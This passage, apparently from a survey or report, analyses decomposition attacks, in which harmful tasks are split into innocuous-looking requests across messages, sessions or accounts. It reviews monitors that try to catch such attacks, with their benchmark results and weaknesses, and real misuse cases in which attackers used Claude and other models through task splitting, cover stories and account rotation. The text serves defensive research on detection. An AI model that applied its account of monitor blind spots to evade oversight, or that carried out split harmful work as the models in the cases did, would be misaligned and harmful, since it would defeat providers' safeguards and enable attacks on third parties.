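The rise in AUC to 0.86 is therefore the better evidence for keeping a history, but it holds only while harmful requests make up a sizable share of what the user sends and all come from one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate between several accounts, but argue that opening them costs money and effort and may itself leave traces.

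## Monitors that read a whole conversation

A provider that cannot connect a user's separate sessions can still read each conversation from the beginning. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed such a monitor for split tasks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. According to Pramod and colleagues, who later rebuilt it, a language model reads all the requests so far each time the user sends a new one, and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation. In the salary example, the question about Dana's whole team would get a low estimate, but the question about the other four should get a higher one because the monitor reads the two together.

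### Accuracy and cost of the sequential monitor

Chen and colleagues tested their monitor on DecomposedHarm, a dataset they made by splitting harmful agent tasks into requests that seem harmless, and people checked the splits. Harmful sequences in the agent part of the dataset typically have seven requests. A label marks the request at which each harmful goal becomes achievable. A flag counts as correct if it comes at or before that request, so even a flag on the first request gets full credit.

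According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen and colleagues compared ten models and found that a small one with a well-designed prompt beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. The re-test supports the finding about small models, since a monitor with only 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 when reading whole conversations built from DecomposedHarm. Chen and colleagues' nine prompts were less dependable, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.96 on Gemma 4, a freely downloadable model from Google. The monitor did worst with the four prompts that included worked examples, giving the top score to so many harmless conversations that no threshold kept the false-positive rate within 10%. Two of those four prompts worked well with another model, Qwen3.6 27B, so a provider would have to test each prompt on the model it plans to use.

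Asking the monitor to reason step by step was not worth the extra output. On Gemma, the monitor produced 49 to 80 times as much output, and the AUC rose by at most 0.04. On Qwen3.6, it produced 38 to 113 times as much, and the AUC fell.

Rereading also takes more compute as a conversation grows. If a conversation has N messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything at each new message reads the equivalent of N(N + 1)/2 messages in total, while a stateless one reads N. For 30 messages, the totals are 465 and 30. A provider can reduce the compute needed by running the monitor only at certain messages, such as those in which the agent acts.

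Chen and colleagues also found that the attack was harder to recognise when every second request was an unrelated harmless task. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between the pieces with a probability of one half, which lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 messages to 42. With Gemma, the AUC changed by at most 0.012, and the share of attacks the monitors caught fell by 1 to 5 percentage points at a 10% false-positive rate. This loss was small, but the dilution was also small compared with the histories for which Brown and colleagues designed their per-user buffer, where harmful requests are much rarer.

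### Agents that start each piece afresh

DecompBench, the benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, shows how agents behave without such a history. It has 253 harmful tasks for agents working with real software, including a database, a code repository and a file store. Each task is a chain of dependent steps, so no single step completes it. A language model split the tasks into 1,522 pieces, about six per task. The researchers gave the agent one piece at a time and cleared the conversation after each, to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Only changes to the files and databases carried over.

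The three guard models that judged the pieces in isolation passed between 96.5% and 97.3% of them. One human annotator reviewed a sample of 150 and agreed with each guard on at least 94%. This is reasonable evidence, but the remaining 3% adds up across a task. If a guard flags 3% of pieces independently, it will flag at least one piece in about a sixth of six-piece tasks. Also, a pass shows only that the guard didn't detect harm, whereas Sun and colleagues' definition requires that the piece *should* pass, and only the human sample bears on whether it should.

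| Agent | Refused whole task | Refused any piece | Completed whole task | Completed split task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies, but better safeguards explain little of this. Refusals accounted for at most a third of any agent's failures on split tasks. The rest were mistakes, and the researchers attribute the two large models' results to overthinking.

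The table also allows a rough estimate of misuse uplift. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none. Jones and colleagues gave their weak models the pieces, but these researchers did not, so their control cannot separate the effect of splitting the tasks from the effect of using a stronger model. GLM-5.3 is a more useful comparison because anyone can download it. It completed 53% of the split tasks, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. On these figures, an attacker with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 would gain nothing by using either of those two models instead, but would gain about 15 percentage points by using GPT-5-mini.

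Keeping the history does not by itself make an agent notice the pattern. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested agents that kept their context throughout a run, on 2,653 tasks made of plausible steps. The worst combination of model and agent software did something harmful in 83% of the tasks. The researchers also gave general-purpose guard models increasing portions of each task description. The guards flagged at most about 4% of tasks from the first step and about 27% from all the steps. The guards' default threshold may be part of the problem. When Pramod and colleagues tuned the threshold of a newer guard, Llama Guard 4, to allow 10% false positives, it caught 83% of their split tasks.

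### Seventeen monitors on the same transcripts

Pramod and colleagues wanted to know when a monitor notices an attack as well as whether it does. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. For the split tasks, they took the requests from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4 write everything else, including the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls. Other transcripts contain prompt injections, or show the agent refusing partway through. The researchers then ran 17 monitor configurations over them, of which four are enough to show the pattern:

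- The single-message monitor reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- The intent monitor reads everything so far and rates the overall goal of the tasks.
- The action monitor also reads everything, but rates only what the agent is doing now.
- The quotation monitor uses one model call to copy out suspicious passages and another to rate them without seeing the rest.

Reading the history helped on all nine models that ran both monitors. The intent monitor's AUC on split tasks was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the single-message monitor's. But with Gemma the single-message monitor already reached 0.90, and it would have been close to 0.5 if every step looked harmless on its own. Many steps in these transcripts must look suspicious even in isolation, which makes them easier to catch than a decomposition in Sun and colleagues' strict sense. Gemma's result also means that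 lack of context cannot be the main reason Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.60 on Brown and colleagues' split requests. Differences in the data and the models must explain most of that gap.

Gemma was shown the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so the replies might have given the goal away. When the researchers regenerated 50 transcripts without showing Gemma the goal, the intent monitor's AUC on the first eight messages barely changed, going from 0.885 to 0.881.

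On split tasks, the action monitor did about as well as the intent monitor (AUC 0.952 against 0.960), but on prompt injections it did far better (0.985 against 0.521). Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that rates the conversation's content finds something alarming in all of them. A provider that wants one monitor for both threats should therefore have it rate the agent's actions.

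All of these monitors raise too many false alarms to act on their own. The single-message, intent and action monitors were each tested on Gemma against two attack types. In five of these six combinations, no threshold kept the false-positive rate down to 2%, because too many harmless transcripts got the top score.

### The harm window

To score timing, Pramod and colleagues number the messages in a transcript and mark three of them. E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. O is the first in which it commits to the user's final goal. O_exec is the first tool call at or after O, which carries the goal out (if no tool call follows, it is O itself). The harm window is

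W = [E, O_exec], where E ≤ O ≤ O_exec.

If t\* is the first message whose suspicion score reaches the monitor's threshold, the flag is early when t\* < E, timely when E ≤ t\* ≤ O_exec, and late when t\* > O_exec. The monitor's recall is the sum of the early, timely and late shares.

Suppose an agent can query the payroll and edit the staff newsletter, and a user wants Dana's salary printed there. In messages 1 to 4, the user asks for the two averages and the agent supplies them. In message 5 the user asks for the difference between the two totals, and in message 6 the agent says it will work out what Dana earns. This is its first breach of the company's rule, so E is 6. Message 7 contains the calculation. In message 8 the user asks the agent to put the figure in the newsletter. The agent agrees in message 9, publishes it in message 10, and confirms in message 11 that it has finished. So O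 is 9, O_exec is 10, and the window runs from 6 to 10.

Now suppose the monitor's score first reaches 5 when the user asks for the second average, 8 when the agent announces the calculation, and 10 when the agent confirms:

| Threshold | First flag | Timing |
|---:|---|---|
| 5 | Message 3 | Early |
| 8 | Message 6 | Timely |
| 10 | Message 11 | Late |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 improves the timing here but can never improve recall. A monitor tuned for recall alone may therefore flag too soon by this measure.

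That is roughly what happened in the tests. The next table gives Gemma's results on split tasks. The recall and timely columns each use the best threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 10%, so a row's two figures may come from different thresholds.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall | Timely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
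| Quotation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues' basic prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

Even these timely shares overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. When they set each threshold beforehand using separate harmless transcripts, the quotation monitor's share fell to 38%, the action monitor's to 21% and the intent monitor's to 4%. Nearly all the lost flags came early, and at most 3% came late.

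The intent monitor did poorly partly because of the scoring rule. The monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which was too early to count as timely because the window can only open on an agent's message. When the researchers counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, its timely share rose from 17% to 41%.

### Whether an early flag is a mistake

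Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that only one had no basis. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which their labels deliberately leave outside the window. The other two flagged steps that were already harmful, where the label had come too late.

When an attacker wants information, the monitor has to act before the agent provides the last piece. In the newsletter example, message 3 is the provider's last chance to withhold the second average. A flag at message 6 counts as timely and can keep the figure out of the newsletter, but by then the user has both averages and can do the subtraction privately.

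Pramod and colleagues object that flagging so early would disrupt an agent's work too much. The disruption is real, but it mainly affects innocent users who begin the same way, and the false-positive rate on harmless transcripts should already reflect it if the test includes enough of these users. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents, adopts the opposite convention and reports how many steps before the first hazard the safeguard's successful interventions come. This measure rewards early warnings, but it would also reward a monitor that flags everything, unless it is read alongside the false-positive rate.

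The timing scores also leave out some of the cases that matter most here. The language model that marked E found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the researchers excluded those from the timing results. The agent also takes no concretely harmful action if the user subtracts the salaries privately, as in the original version of the example. The harm window suits agents that carry out the harm themselves better than chatbots that supply the user with the parts.

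Refusals cause a different kind of error. In one set of transcripts, the agent refuses just before doing something harmful. The action monitor flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, always before the refusal. The intent monitor flagged more than 80% on nearly every model and gave the refusal itself a high score, apparently because an agent that suspects fraud says so when it refuses. Such a flag might still help a provider decide whether to review the account, but it prevents no harm in that conversation.

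### Monitoring the agent's internal state

All the monitors so far read text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, instead measured how the agent's internal state changes as a conversation proceeds. Their system, DART, reads a long list of numbers that the model computes from the conversation so far. Call this list h₀ at the start and hₜ₊₁ after message t. From examples of harmful and harmless runs, the researchers find a direction u in which harmful messages tend to push the state. The running score is the sum of all the pushes along u, and the intermediate states cancel out:

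Aₜ = (h₁ − h₀)·u + (h₂ − h₁)·u + … + (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ)·u = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀)·u.

DART can therefore compute the score from only the first and current states, without rereading the transcript. It added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step.

Ordinary work also moves the state slightly along u, and these small movements add up over a long run. Wang and colleagues correct for this by removing from u the average harmless movement and the main ways in which harmless movements vary. On a benchmark of planted instructions, where only about a quarter of each run carried any sign of the attack, the correction raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

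On MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of harmful tasks split over several turns, DART caught every attack on all six models, with an average false-alarm rate of 12%. The attack success rate fell from 84% to 25%. Some attacks still succeeded because DART only inserts a warning and lets the agent continue, so some warnings must have come too late or had no effect. The benchmark probably made detection easier, because every turn advances the attack and the pieces seem less innocent than DecompBench's. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the same three agents refused 7% to 24% of the split tasks from MT-AgentRisk but only 2% to 6% of those from DecompBench.

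### Judging an answer together with its request

Anthropic's exchange classifier applies the same principle to a single answer. The older pair of classifiers missed answers that looked harmless without their prompts. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how attackers could scatter fragments of a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking prompt, so that the model put the question together only when it replied. Both weaknesses arose because each classifier lacked information that the other had.

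The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches as the model writes it, reading each batch together with the prompt. This gives the classifier the information it needs to recognise when the model reassembles a scattered question in its reply or uses a substitution that the prompt set up.

A classifier that works while the model is still writing must judge an exchange before it ends, but its training examples carry one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the classifier towards a score of 50% on that shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training of their least compute-intensive classifier, a probe that reads the model's internal state, so that the words with the highest harm scores count most. The probe can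 then treat the beginning as harmless and react when the harmful part arrives. It also learns to avoid isolated high scores in harmless exchanges, since a single flag would cut the answer off.

In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic first and passes on about 5.5% for further checking. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness. Running the system adds roughly 1% to the computation a model uses, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

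In these tests, the testers succeeded only if the model answered set questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in dangerous detail. When a task is split, no single answer has to be dangerous, so a low rate of successful attacks in this test is little evidence about split tasks. Even if both salary questions came up in one conversation, the tests do not show whether a classifier trained to find forbidden content would connect the two averages. If the questions came up in separate conversations, the classifier would never process them together.

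## Task splitting in real misuse, 2025 and 2026

Experiments can measure how often split tasks succeed, but not whether criminals and spies actually split them. Evidence of that comes from AI companies, which can see what people ask of their models, and from security researchers, who find what attackers leave behind. Anthropic published reports of real cases in November 2025 and September 2026, and security researchers at Cisco Talos published one in August 2026. In many of these cases the attackers also lied about who they were or what the work was for, so it is hard to tell how much the splitting itself helped them.

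### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

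The attackers had built software that took a target from a human operator and divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Separate instances of Claude did the jobs, and according to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate in isolation. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results across sessions, as the user does in the salary example. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

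This resembles a decomposition attack, but some of the jobs looked innocent only with a cover story. Claude collected passwords from the targets' systems, sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and documented the attacks so that other operators could take over. A classifier would have good reason to block such requests unless the target appeared to have agreed to a security test, so the attackers posed as staff of a cybersecurity firm. Anthropic's full report calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to cooperate, but its shorter summary, published under the same title, mentions the splitting first. Neither includes transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. Requests that needed the cover story do not meet Sun and colleagues' definition, so at least part of the campaign was an ordinary jailbreak.

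### Doubts about the report

Outside researchers mainly questioned how new and how autonomous the attack was. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same attackers had reached them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that readers still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the affair "a marketing stunt".

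Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. He also agreed that the operation was not fully automatic. People built the software around Claude, which was the hardest part. The figure of 80% to 90% describes work during the attacks, so it apparently excludes the work of building the software. Klein still thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic corrected one claim the day after publication, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

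These critics were not much concerned with task splitting, but the lack of published evidence also means that outsiders have only Anthropic's word that each job looked legitimate. The company has some interest in believing this, because missing a request that nobody could have recognised as harmful is less embarrassing than missing one that a better classifier would have caught.

### How Anthropic noticed

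Anthropic has disclosed little about how it detected the campaign. The full report mentions only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Sloan (2025), in *Claude is listening*, noted this omission and argued that Anthropic must have detected the campaign through the records it stores of Claude Code sessions.

Anthropic's later statements also make it seem likely that the company combined evidence from separate sessions in 2025. On a page about privacy, Anthropic writes that state-sponsored espionage becomes visible only when its classifiers can look across many requests. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the most sophisticated misuse can involve several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. But Anthropic wrote both passages to defend its rule of keeping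 such traffic for 30 days, and neither describes how the investigation began.

A much simpler monitor, such as a request counter, may have raised the first alarm. At its peak the campaign sent several requests a second, which a counter could detect without reading any prompts. A counter is also a stateful monitor, but it measures volume rather than purpose, so it would also flag any customer with busy automated software.

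Anthropic spent ten days mapping the rest of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the group had used "sophisticated network infrastructure" to get round the company's detection. This suggests that the group's accounts were hard to link. After the attack, Anthropic began to develop new techniques for investigating large, distributed operations like this one.

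### Logs that criminals left online

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, collected logs of criminals' prompts to AI programming tools. Tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the user's machine. Nick Biasini of Talos explains in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that some criminals exposed theirs on the internet by mistake.

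Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection", whichever model the attackers used. It found no sophisticated tricks, and a false claim of permission was often enough. Splitting risky work across several sessions and files also worked well, but it was one of several methods, and Talos did not count how often attackers used each. The title of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, therefore gives splitting more prominence than the study supports.

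The clearest example of splitting is an attack toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, and no agent had the full objective. Talos found that the toolkit had broken into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that the models had resisted. It considers the division of labour the toolkit's main way of avoiding refusals. Programmers also divide work among agents for convenience, but the operators seem to have worded the agents' instructions to avoid refusals too, which supports Talos's reading.

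In other cases the models resisted. One objected to further work on a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after supplying a working version. Another asked a user for proof of authorisation before it would test a company's systems. One attacker spent a long time arguing with a guarded model, then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. The guarded model evidently added little to that attacker's ability to do harm.

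The logs cannot show how common any of this is, because they come from people careless enough to expose them and Talos does not give the number of logs or people. People who gave up after a refusal probably left fewer criminal tools behind, so the researchers were less likely to notice them, which would make guardrails look weaker than they are. Some of the people in the logs may also have had permission for what they were doing. Talos admits it often could not tell a professional security tester from someone pretending to be one. Biasini had some sympathy for the models here, since they have to serve people whose job is to find security flaws.

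The evidence on individual cases is also uneven. One French-speaking operator had a list of 9,180 internet hosts to attack and collected data from 54 targets. Talos recovered the operator's tools and standing instructions to the AI but no conversations, so this case provides no evidence of what the model refused.

A log on the user's machine also does not record whether the provider had privately flagged the account. The study is good evidence that safeguards often failed to stop real criminals when they made their requests, but it hardly tests account-level review. Talos had an advantage over any per-query safeguard because it could read a person's separate sessions together, along with the files those sessions produced.

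### Patterns in Anthropic's 2026 threat report

A provider can make the same comparison if it keeps the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they don't show how often attackers split tasks. The report also rarely explains which signal first led Anthropic to an operation. But several cases show what a reviewer would have missed by looking at only one request.

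One Iranian attacker's use of Claude nearly repeated the laboratory comparison. The attacker used free accounts under 16 single-operator organisations to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. When the attacker divided the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions, the safeguards performed "less consistently". The agents in DecompBench showed the same pattern, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the attacker's smaller requests, so the size of the drop is unknown.

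A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because the group returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

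In a third case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that the requests for quotations, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane, and an honest buyer would send the same ones. The manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to get round European trade controls. A monitor could have exposed the scheme by reading just one of those briefings, but it would still have needed the manager's request history to identify which mundane requests were part of the scheme.

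Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology. It writes that sophisticated users can make each exchange look beneficial, and that the warning signs appear only when someone reads the activity as a whole. But the first of its five biology cases began with a single request. In May 2026 a per-query classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in the five cases intended harm.

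The platform also used a service with zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. Anthropic describes this as a way to hide the content. A history-aware monitor also cannot connect requests if the provider does not keep them.

### Accounts that did not match people

Brown and colleagues expected cost and traces to limit attackers who rotate between accounts. Anthropic's cases support the point about traces, since the company did find the accounts, but cost does not seem to have deterred the attackers much. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts to collect Claude's answers to train other models. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, the platform's operator regained access within days.

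The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of the biology cases, an account that seemed to belong to one user was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to write a grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The account's history mixed requests from unrelated people, which Sun and colleagues warn about.

The evidence may also be split among several companies. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters sent about 2.4 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 real people. Models from other companies suggested replies for the studio's human workers and produced the profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies. In another case, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign of fake social media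 posts in Kenya.

According to Anthropic, the dating deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. They did forbid the characters to admit that they were automated, which was at least a clue. The studio repeated the same deception on a very large scale. This was not a decomposition attack, because nobody combined the answers into a forbidden result. A monitor could have noticed the repetition without working out how separate requests fitted together.

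### Deliberate splitting and work with many steps

People divide large projects into parts even when they aren't hiding anything. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group in which one AI agent divided up the reconnaissance and gave the parts to many others working in parallel, which made the work faster. The group also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each one began with the context of the whole campaign. Someone splitting the work to hide its purpose from the model would have had reason to withhold that context.

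Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration (coordinating many steps and tools), rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The finding does not show how many of the attackers were also trying to disguise the steps.

Evidence of intent has to come from something other than the splitting itself. The Iranian attacker moved to smaller requests and the safeguards then did worse, and the group in Yemen lied about what its software was for. The 2025 espionage group probably split tasks for both convenience and concealment, since its software needed small jobs to run with little supervision, and those jobs also hid the purpose from Claude. A per-query safeguard has the same difficulty with either motive. A stateful monitor should catch work divided only for convenience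 more easily, because the stored sessions are more likely to contain the plans and target lists.

An explosion in Las Vegas is a disputed example for this reason. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier died in a Tesla Cybertruck that blew up outside the Trump hotel there, and police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. Much of what he asked was ordinary, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet. If a search engine would have worked as well, this was not a decomposition attack in Sun and colleagues' sense. His series of questions can look like task splitting, but most people look things up one at a time, and there is no public evidence that he asked his questions separately to get past a safeguard.

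## An online monitor that compares accounts

Several of the campaigns in Anthropic's reports used dozens or thousands of accounts. The buffer that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025 keeps a separate record for each user, so an attacker who spreads a task over 50 accounts leaves 50 short records, each with perhaps one mildly suspicious request. To see those requests together, a provider has to compare what different customers ask.

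Anthropic was comparing accounts by 2024, but only after the fact. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that takes a large sample of past conversations and groups those with similar content, so that staff can look for patterns. In one group, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. An attacker may finish a split task long before anyone examines the sample. Anthropic also takes no automatic action based on the groups alone, because some of the users in them may be innocent. It warns that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

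In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, which describes a monitor that compares accounts while requests are still coming in. The paper covers hacking with AI agents. To test the monitor, they built an attack in which one model splits a hacking task among other agents, giving each only a little of the context. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's transcript at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by agents.

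### How the monitor handles a request

The monitor does the cheap steps for every request and the expensive one rarely:

1. A first monitor scores the request for signs of misuse. An ordinary monitor would stop here.
2. An embedding model turns the request into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster, which is the average of the vectors already in it, and assigns the request to the nearest. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
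4. If the request looks suspicious, the system stores an excerpt with the cluster, along with the score and an identifier for the session.
5. Once the request or its cluster has enough suspicious evidence against it, a second language model reads the cluster's most suspicious excerpts and decides whether to allow the request.

The second model is instructed to give more weight to related offensive steps in several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions vulnerabilities or a hacking contest.

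Suppose one account asks for the average salary in Dana's team and another asks for the average without her. The questions are worded almost alike, so they would probably land in the same cluster, and a second model that read both could recognize that the answers together would reveal Dana's salary. But the system stores only requests that the first monitor finds at least slightly suspicious, so if it rates both as ordinary, the second model never sees them. The design therefore depends on pieces that look slightly suspicious, and the best-disguised tasks give it the least evidence. Such pieces can still meet the strict definition from Sun, Zhao and colleagues, in which each piece deserves to pass, because a request can look a little odd and still deserve to pass.

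Giving the second model selected excerpts instead of the whole history may also make it more accurate. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a Claude model that read the complete log of all sessions with one that read at most 50 selected items. On attacks that were visible only across sessions, the model with the full log had about half the recall it had on another set of attacks, although the log was well within the length it could read at once. The model with the selected items did not have a comparable drop. The evidence is modest because each set had only 54 scenarios and Azarafrooz works for a security vendor.

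### Why weak evidence adds up

An invented example shows how clustering helps to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the first monitor marks 30% of harmful requests as suspicious and 3% of harmless ones, which is much too unreliable to justify refusing anyone. Suppose also that the marks are independent, and that the system calls the second model once a cluster contains three marked requests. A cluster of ten harmful requests will then reach three marks 62% of the time, and a cluster of ten harmless ones only 0.3% of the time. The harmful cluster is therefore over 200 times as likely to reach the threshold, although a single harmful request is only ten times as likely to be marked as a harmless one.

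Clusters also fill up with harmless requests from other users. A cluster of 100 harmless requests has a 58% chance of collecting three marks by accident. The second model can still clear such clusters, but it has to do so far more often, and it will sometimes be wrong. The monitor's advantage should therefore shrink as harmless traffic grows, and Brown and colleagues report that it does when the volume of that traffic becomes very large.

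### What each request costs

In principle, the system could regroup everything whenever a request arrived, so that the clusters were always as good as possible. This would take far too long. With M clusters, finding the nearest one takes M comparisons, while comparing every pair of cluster centres takes

M(M − 1)/2.

For 10,000 clusters, that is 10,000 comparisons versus about 50 million, which the system would have to repeat for each new request. In the tests, the computation needed to assign requests closely followed the first figure, and stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

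A call to the second model costs much more than a comparison of vectors, so what matters most is how often it happens. If the first score costs a, each comparison costs c, a call to the second model costs J and a share p of requests needs one, then

average cost per request = a + cM + pJ.

Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic, which suggests that p is around 0.01. At that rate, a call that used 100 times as much compute as the first score would only double the monitor's average compute per request. The delay falls on people whose requests land in a suspicious cluster, even if they had nothing to do with the requests that made it suspicious.

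Always adding to existing clusters has a drawback too, because the system can end up with two neighbouring clusters where one would have been better. This caused problems when testers later attacked the monitor.

### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers mixed attacks into simulated traffic and counted how many campaigns each monitor caught and how many harmless conversations it wrongly flagged. The table compares the monitors at equal false-positive rates and at equal recall, for the mix with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one.

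| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts helped in every case. At equal false-positive rates, it raised recall by about 11 points, which is a modest gain given that the attack was designed to defeat the standard monitor, and a third of the campaigns still got through. The last two rows show a more impressive gain. A provider that wanted to catch 85% of campaigns would wrongly flag fewer than half as many harmless conversations as it would with the standard monitor.

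The monitor also caught campaigns sooner. At the setting with 4.30% false positives, it needed 25.4 harmful steps to flag a campaign near the slow end of its detections. The standard monitor needed 37.2 at a setting where it caught 68.3% of campaigns. That is about 30% earlier, but an attacker can still do a lot of hacking in 25 steps. The split tasks in DecompBench had about six pieces each, and an attack that short could be over before the monitor had enough evidence to flag it.

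A false-positive rate of 1.47% sounds low. In a million harmless conversations, it means 14,700 wrong flags. At a hundred to one, those million conversations come with 10,000 harmful ones, so even if the monitor flagged every one of the 10,000, most of its flags would be wrong. (The exact share is unclear because the recall figures count campaigns, not conversations.)

A provider can improve these odds by first filtering out traffic unrelated to computer security, and Brown and colleagues write that their monitor works better when the defender can do this. But then the false flags fall mostly on people who do security work. The second model's instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI gives its customers a similar warning about its own safeguards, under which an account that crosses a threshold can lose access to the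 model for seven days.

The tests used security exercises as stand-ins for criminal attacks. In many of them, the solver has to find a hidden string in a practice system, which harms nobody and is something students do for coursework. A request counted as harmful if the researchers' attacking software sent it, even though a student might have sent the same one. Real criminals may be easier to catch, since those in the Cisco Talos logs often asked for plainly criminal work under a thin pretext. But the monitor may have more trouble clearing innocent users. If a class of 30 students practises on the same exercise, 30 accounts will send similar, suspicious requests. Unless the simulated background contained plenty of such users, the false-positive rates in the table are too low.

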